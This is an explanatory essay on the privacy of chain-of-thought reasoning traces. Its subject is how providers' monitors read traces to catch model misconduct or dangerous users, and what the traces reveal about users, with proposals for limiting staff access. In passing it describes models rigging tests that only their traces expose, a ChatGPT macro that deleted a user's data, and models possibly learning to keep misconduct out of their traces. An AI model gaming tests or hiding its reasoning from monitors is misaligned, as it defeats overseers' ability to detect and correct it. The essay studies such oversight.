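Police reports and alerts to parents usually result from something a user wrote. Providers can also monitor what the model writes before it replies. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, repeats parts of the user's message and adds guesses about the user. Anyone who reads it may therefore learn things the user never told anybody.

People used to get a chatbot to write out its reasoning by asking it to "think step by step". Developers now train models to do this before answering, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains. OpenAI can read the resulting trace, but calls it a "private space" for the model because training doesn't penalize what the model writes there.

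Users often can't see a model's reasoning. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it wrote that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users", according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) asked a later model, o3, to reason in the open, and 35% of the time it replied that it could not share its internal reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 study lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model as models from other developers that give full access to their traces. Whether people can check what a model wrote about them therefore depends on which product they use.

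### Checking the model and checking the user

Providers read traces mainly to catch misconduct by the model, such as deception or cheating at a task. A model that has rigged a test may hand over code that looks normal, while the trick appears in its trace. In 13 evaluations, OpenAI compared reading the trace with reading only the model's actions and answers. Reading the trace worked substantially better in almost every setting.

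Much of this monitoring covers OpenAI's own use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for internal traffic, starting with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and finally a human response. For public use, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names both misalignment, a fault in the model, and misuse by the user as dangers.

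A trace could help with both. If a model writes that someone seems to be planning a poisoning, a scanner can use that statement as a flag. OpenAI's descriptions of trace monitoring focus on the model and don't make clear how far the company also searches consumers' traces for dangerous users. But some of the scanners that read users' messages are reasoning models, so they write traces about the user too.

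Checking the model and checking the user involve different information subjects. The subject of a model check is software, which has no privacy to lose. The user appears only because the reasoning trace repeats what they wrote, and the check can usually be done without identifying them. A check on the user is about that person, and it can't lead to a ban or a police report unless the provider can identify the account.

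In practice, a check on the user can become a check on the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models judge past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT had written an Excel macro that deleted all the user's data.

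In another case, a user wanted help rewording a message that begged somebody for a gift card. The judge flagged the conversation for possible user distress because of the pleas in the message. On a closer look, the conversation resembled a romance scam. Sheahan writes that if the user meant to mislead someone, OpenAI would treat the case as human misuse, which can lead to action against the account.

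These judges read the conversations rather than ChatGPT's traces, but they also produce a model's guess about a person. The case also changed the transmission principle. The user had left on a setting that let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and a search for ChatGPT's mistakes produced a suspicion about the user. The person asked for the gift card would probably be glad of the discovery. But stopping a possible scam needs its own justification, because the user's permission was for improving the models.

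### From a message to a report

In this invented example, Marta asks a chatbot about her medication. The table separates what she said from what the model guessed.

| Stage | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "They put my lithium up and now my hands shake. Can I skip tonight's dose? I'm driving my son to school at seven." | Marta's statement |
| Trace | "The user takes lithium, and the dose went up." | Marta's statement, repeated |
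| Trace | "Probably bipolar disorder." | Guess about illness |
| Trace | "A parent, perhaps in their thirties." | Marta's statement that she has a son, and a guess about age |
| Trace | "Shaking can mean too much lithium. They should call the prescriber before the next dose." | Medical knowledge, applied to Marta's statement |
| Trace | "Some people skip doses to save up pills. Consider suicide risk." | Guess about intent |
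| Monitor's report | "Self-harm, medium. Bipolar user may be stockpiling medication." | Two guesses |

The only fact in the report that came from Marta is that she takes medication. Doctors also prescribe lithium for depression, so the diagnosis may be wrong. A lithium overdose is dangerous, so when the model was deciding how to answer, it was reasonable to consider that she might be saving up pills. But the report makes that possibility from the trace look like a finding about her.

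Marta sent her message to get an answer. She is the subject of the diagnosis but didn't send it, and the report discloses it to a recipient she didn't choose. If the reviewer opens the trace, her son is a subject as well.

A rule against guessing would make the chatbot worse. The line about too much lithium is the most useful one in the trace, and the model had to go beyond what Marta said to write it. Like the output of automated scans, the model's guesses create a new information flow only when they go into a report for someone else.

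The report's contents should depend on its purpose. A reviewer checking whether the model gave safe advice about lithium needs the drug, the symptom and the reply, but not Marta's age, her diagnosis or the mention of her son. If the purpose is to check whether she is in danger, the reviewer needs her actual words, which contain no sign that she wants to die.

### How much private information traces contain

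In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiment on private details in reasoning traces. They combined 20 invented profiles, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions, with eight tasks such as booking a restaurant. For each profile, detail and task, they asked the model whether it would share the detail, which made 4,160 questions. The prompt also told the model to use placeholders instead of the real details in its reasoning.

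Models rarely followed that instruction. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one real detail. Green and colleagues examined a sample of these leaks and found that about three-quarters were simple repetition. For example, when asked about somebody's age, the model wrote the age down and then reasoned about whether to share it.

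When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens (word fragments) instead of 175, the answers revealed less private information, but the share of reasoning traces that used private details rose by about 12 percentage points. An answer that reveals no private details is therefore no evidence that the trace didn't use them.

These were 2025 models, but newer results are similar. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026) tested models that had to keep records about other people confidential. Depending on the model, 3–49% of replies had protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer, and telling models to leave personal data out of their reasoning did not significantly help. Counting reasoning and answers together, the larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in 3% of replies, compared with 65% for the older Qwen3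 8B. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, and a filter that searches for the original wording would miss these translations.

### Whether a monitor can pass on only what a reviewer needs

An automated monitor could read the whole reasoning trace and pass only the relevant part to a reviewer. It would have to judge what that reviewer needs, and researchers have tested models on similar judgments.

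In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that remember their users. They invented ten people, each with about 147 remembered details, and had models write messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. Each person had about 46 tasks, and the models attempted each task five times. A detail counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once to somebody who should not have had it.

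| Model | Details revealed where they didn't belong | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column shows a worst case, because it counts even one slip in more than 200 messages. For GPT-5, the rate was 0.1% after a single task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt at each. But a monitor that reads everything a person writes also has many chances to slip.

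The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial details the office needed and 14% of those it didn't need. A monitor with the same fault would correctly tell a reviewer about a suicide risk but also mention the user's divorce. Instructing GPT-5 to be more careful didn't solve this, because it then left out necessary details along with unnecessary ones.

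The test has weaknesses. GPT-5 judged which details were appropriate to share by imitating people with three different attitudes to privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three judgements agreed. This removes doubtful cases, but the test still relies on a model's judgement of the norms, the kind of substitute that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticised. The models are also more than a year old.

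Training can improve a model's judgment. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, first told models to work out which details a task required before they answered. They then trained models with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for inappropriate disclosures. The training used only 700 invented examples, according to the abstract that the security expert Schneier, in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, reprints. Microsoft reports these results on a standard test, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3:

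| Model | Leakage: before → told to reason → trained | Helpfulness: before → told to reason → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% → 28.8% → 31.1% | 1.78 → 1.17 → 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% → 42.8% → 33.9% | 2.37 → 2.27 → 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% → 21.3% → 18.5% | 1.05 → 1.29 → 1.18 |

Training worked well for two of these models but did not help Llama, which already leaked the least. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that the instruction alone also reduced leaks from larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, but again made them less helpful.

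Lan and colleagues' method protects private information in the answer but can expose more of it in the reasoning trace, because the model has to list the details it should withhold. For example, when withholding Marta's lithium use from her employer, the model may write "lithium" in its reasoning to rule it out. Someone who reads the trace then has a list of what she would least like to share.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning improves a model's discretion. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3 revealed fewer inappropriate details than the ordinary version. *Loose Lips* (October 2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, found that reasoning versions of Qwen generally leaked more. The results may differ because the first test involved a single message and the second a conversation of several turns. A monitor that files one short report would be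 closer to the first test, while an investigative agent that answers a reviewer's questions would be closer to the second.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model, or training it further, for a harmless purpose can break its ability to judge what to share. One model trained to be more helpful mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider would therefore have to retest its monitor after every update.

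None of these experiments tested a safety monitor that reports to a human reviewer, so their evidence is indirect. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker comes closest to what such a monitor would need. For each item, it identifies the five elements of the information flow and then decides whether to share or withhold the item. In live tasks with three software tools, it reduced the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 from 28.6% to 16.7%. This is a useful improvement, but a monitor that gave reviewers unnecessary information in one case out of six would still disclose too much to be relied on. For now, providers should use a report format that limits what can be included, rather than trust a model to leave out unnecessary details.

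### Four ways to limit what staff see

| Design | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity only | The report has no free text | OpenAI has previewed it for business customers; a proposal for consumers' traces |
| Redaction | Software removes user details before staff read a trace | OpenAI removes identifying details from chats it studies; researchers have tested filters on traces |
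| Separate checks | Findings about the model and findings about the user go to different teams | A proposal; OpenAI limits one check by user settings, but its findings can lead to account action |
| Correction by users | Users see and contest the guesses about them | A proposal |

If the monitor reported only a category and severity, Marta's report would shrink to "self-harm, medium". This removes the diagnosis, but it also hides that the rating rests on a guess. The monitor could add a field showing whether the user stated the danger or the model inferred it. Marta's report would then read "self-harm, medium, inferred", and a reviewer would know to look at her message first.

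Sheahan's judges already score faults in ChatGPT from 0 to 7, and the stronger judges' scores agreed better with those of human experts. But the judges also quote the conversation and describe the apparent effect on the user. Engineers need some of this detail to fix a fault, so a score alone is more suitable for a first alert than for a diagnosis.

**Redaction.** Ahrend and colleagues came closest to testing the removal of user details from traces. They put eleven kinds of personal data into prompts for six models and then asked for the data directly. The models repeated it in 52% of ordinary runs and in 86% of runs that required step-by-step reasoning. These figures therefore don't measure how often personal data appears in everyday traces.

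They then tried several filters. One that used Claude Opus caught the most, about 85% of the leaked details on average. It was nearly perfect on text from Llama and did very badly on text from DeepSeek-R1, where simple rules that look for patterns such as phone numbers worked best. If a trace contains five identifying details and a filter catches each one independently with a probability of 0.85, the chance that it catches all five is only

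$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44$$

More than half of such traces would reach staff with at least one detail intact. The filters also targeted names, numbers and other identifiers. Ahrend and colleagues did not test health information or paraphrases, so a trace could pass every filter and still contain "probably bipolar disorder".

When Green and colleagues replaced private details in reasoning traces before the models answered, the models' usefulness fell by about 8 points on average. A provider can avoid this by leaving the original trace unchanged and redacting only the copy for staff.

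Redacting a copy is also safer than training models to keep private details out of their traces, which is the aim of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This difficulty helps oversight because a model that can't control its trace can't easily keep misconduct out of it, but it hurts privacy because the model can't keep Marta's illness out either. A model that learned to leave out her illness could probably leave out misconduct too.

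That may be starting to happen. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their traces, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. If that prediction is right, reading traces will catch less misconduct, but the traces may still contain many details about users. The argument for letting staff read them would get weaker each year, so a provider should check whether it still holds.

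Some checks on the model may not need private conversations. OpenAI compared how often its models misbehaved in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and in real use. It removed identifying details from users' conversations and reported only overall rates. The rates in the public chats predicted those in real use surprisingly well. A provider could therefore often start with public chats to measure a known fault, and turn to private ones for the rare or new problems that Sheahan's method is meant to find.

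The gift-card case shows why a provider might want an information barrier between the team that fixes the model and the team that bans users. Without one, people who allow their chats to be used to improve the model are more exposed to enforcement than people who refuse. A complete barrier would be indefensible, because an engineer who came across a credible plan to kill somebody would have to ignore it. The provider could instead let engineers report only serious and imminent danger to life.

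The monitor could also be split into separate AI agents. In *1-2-3 Check* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues used separate agents to extract information and to classify it, so that each had less to handle. In a safety monitor, the agent that writes to the reviewer could receive only the items an earlier agent had approved. It could not mention Marta's son, because it would never have read about him.

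The surveys and interviews about chats, memory and alerts did not cover reasoning traces, so any judgment about what users would accept rests on analogy. The closest evidence comes from the interviews in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. Participants wanted to know where remembered information came from and to control where it could be used, how long it lasted and who had access to it. They were less keen on deciding message by message, and four of the eight who discussed switches for individual messages declined them. A record that users could consult would fit these preferences better than a warning every time a model made a guess.

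Like a doctor's notes, a model's reasoning trace combines what a person reported with what the writer suspects. Doctors normally keep the two apart, so a colleague can tell a complaint from a diagnosis. Traces follow no such convention, and the models that write them are much less accountable for a wrong guess. If a trace is instead compared to rough working on scrap paper, nobody would expect an outsider to read it at all.

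When a provider restricts an account, it could show the user the guesses that the reviewer relied on, so that the user can correct them, and keep the rest of the trace hidden. Marta could answer the suspicion about stockpiling in a sentence, by explaining that she asked about one dose because she had to drive in the morning.
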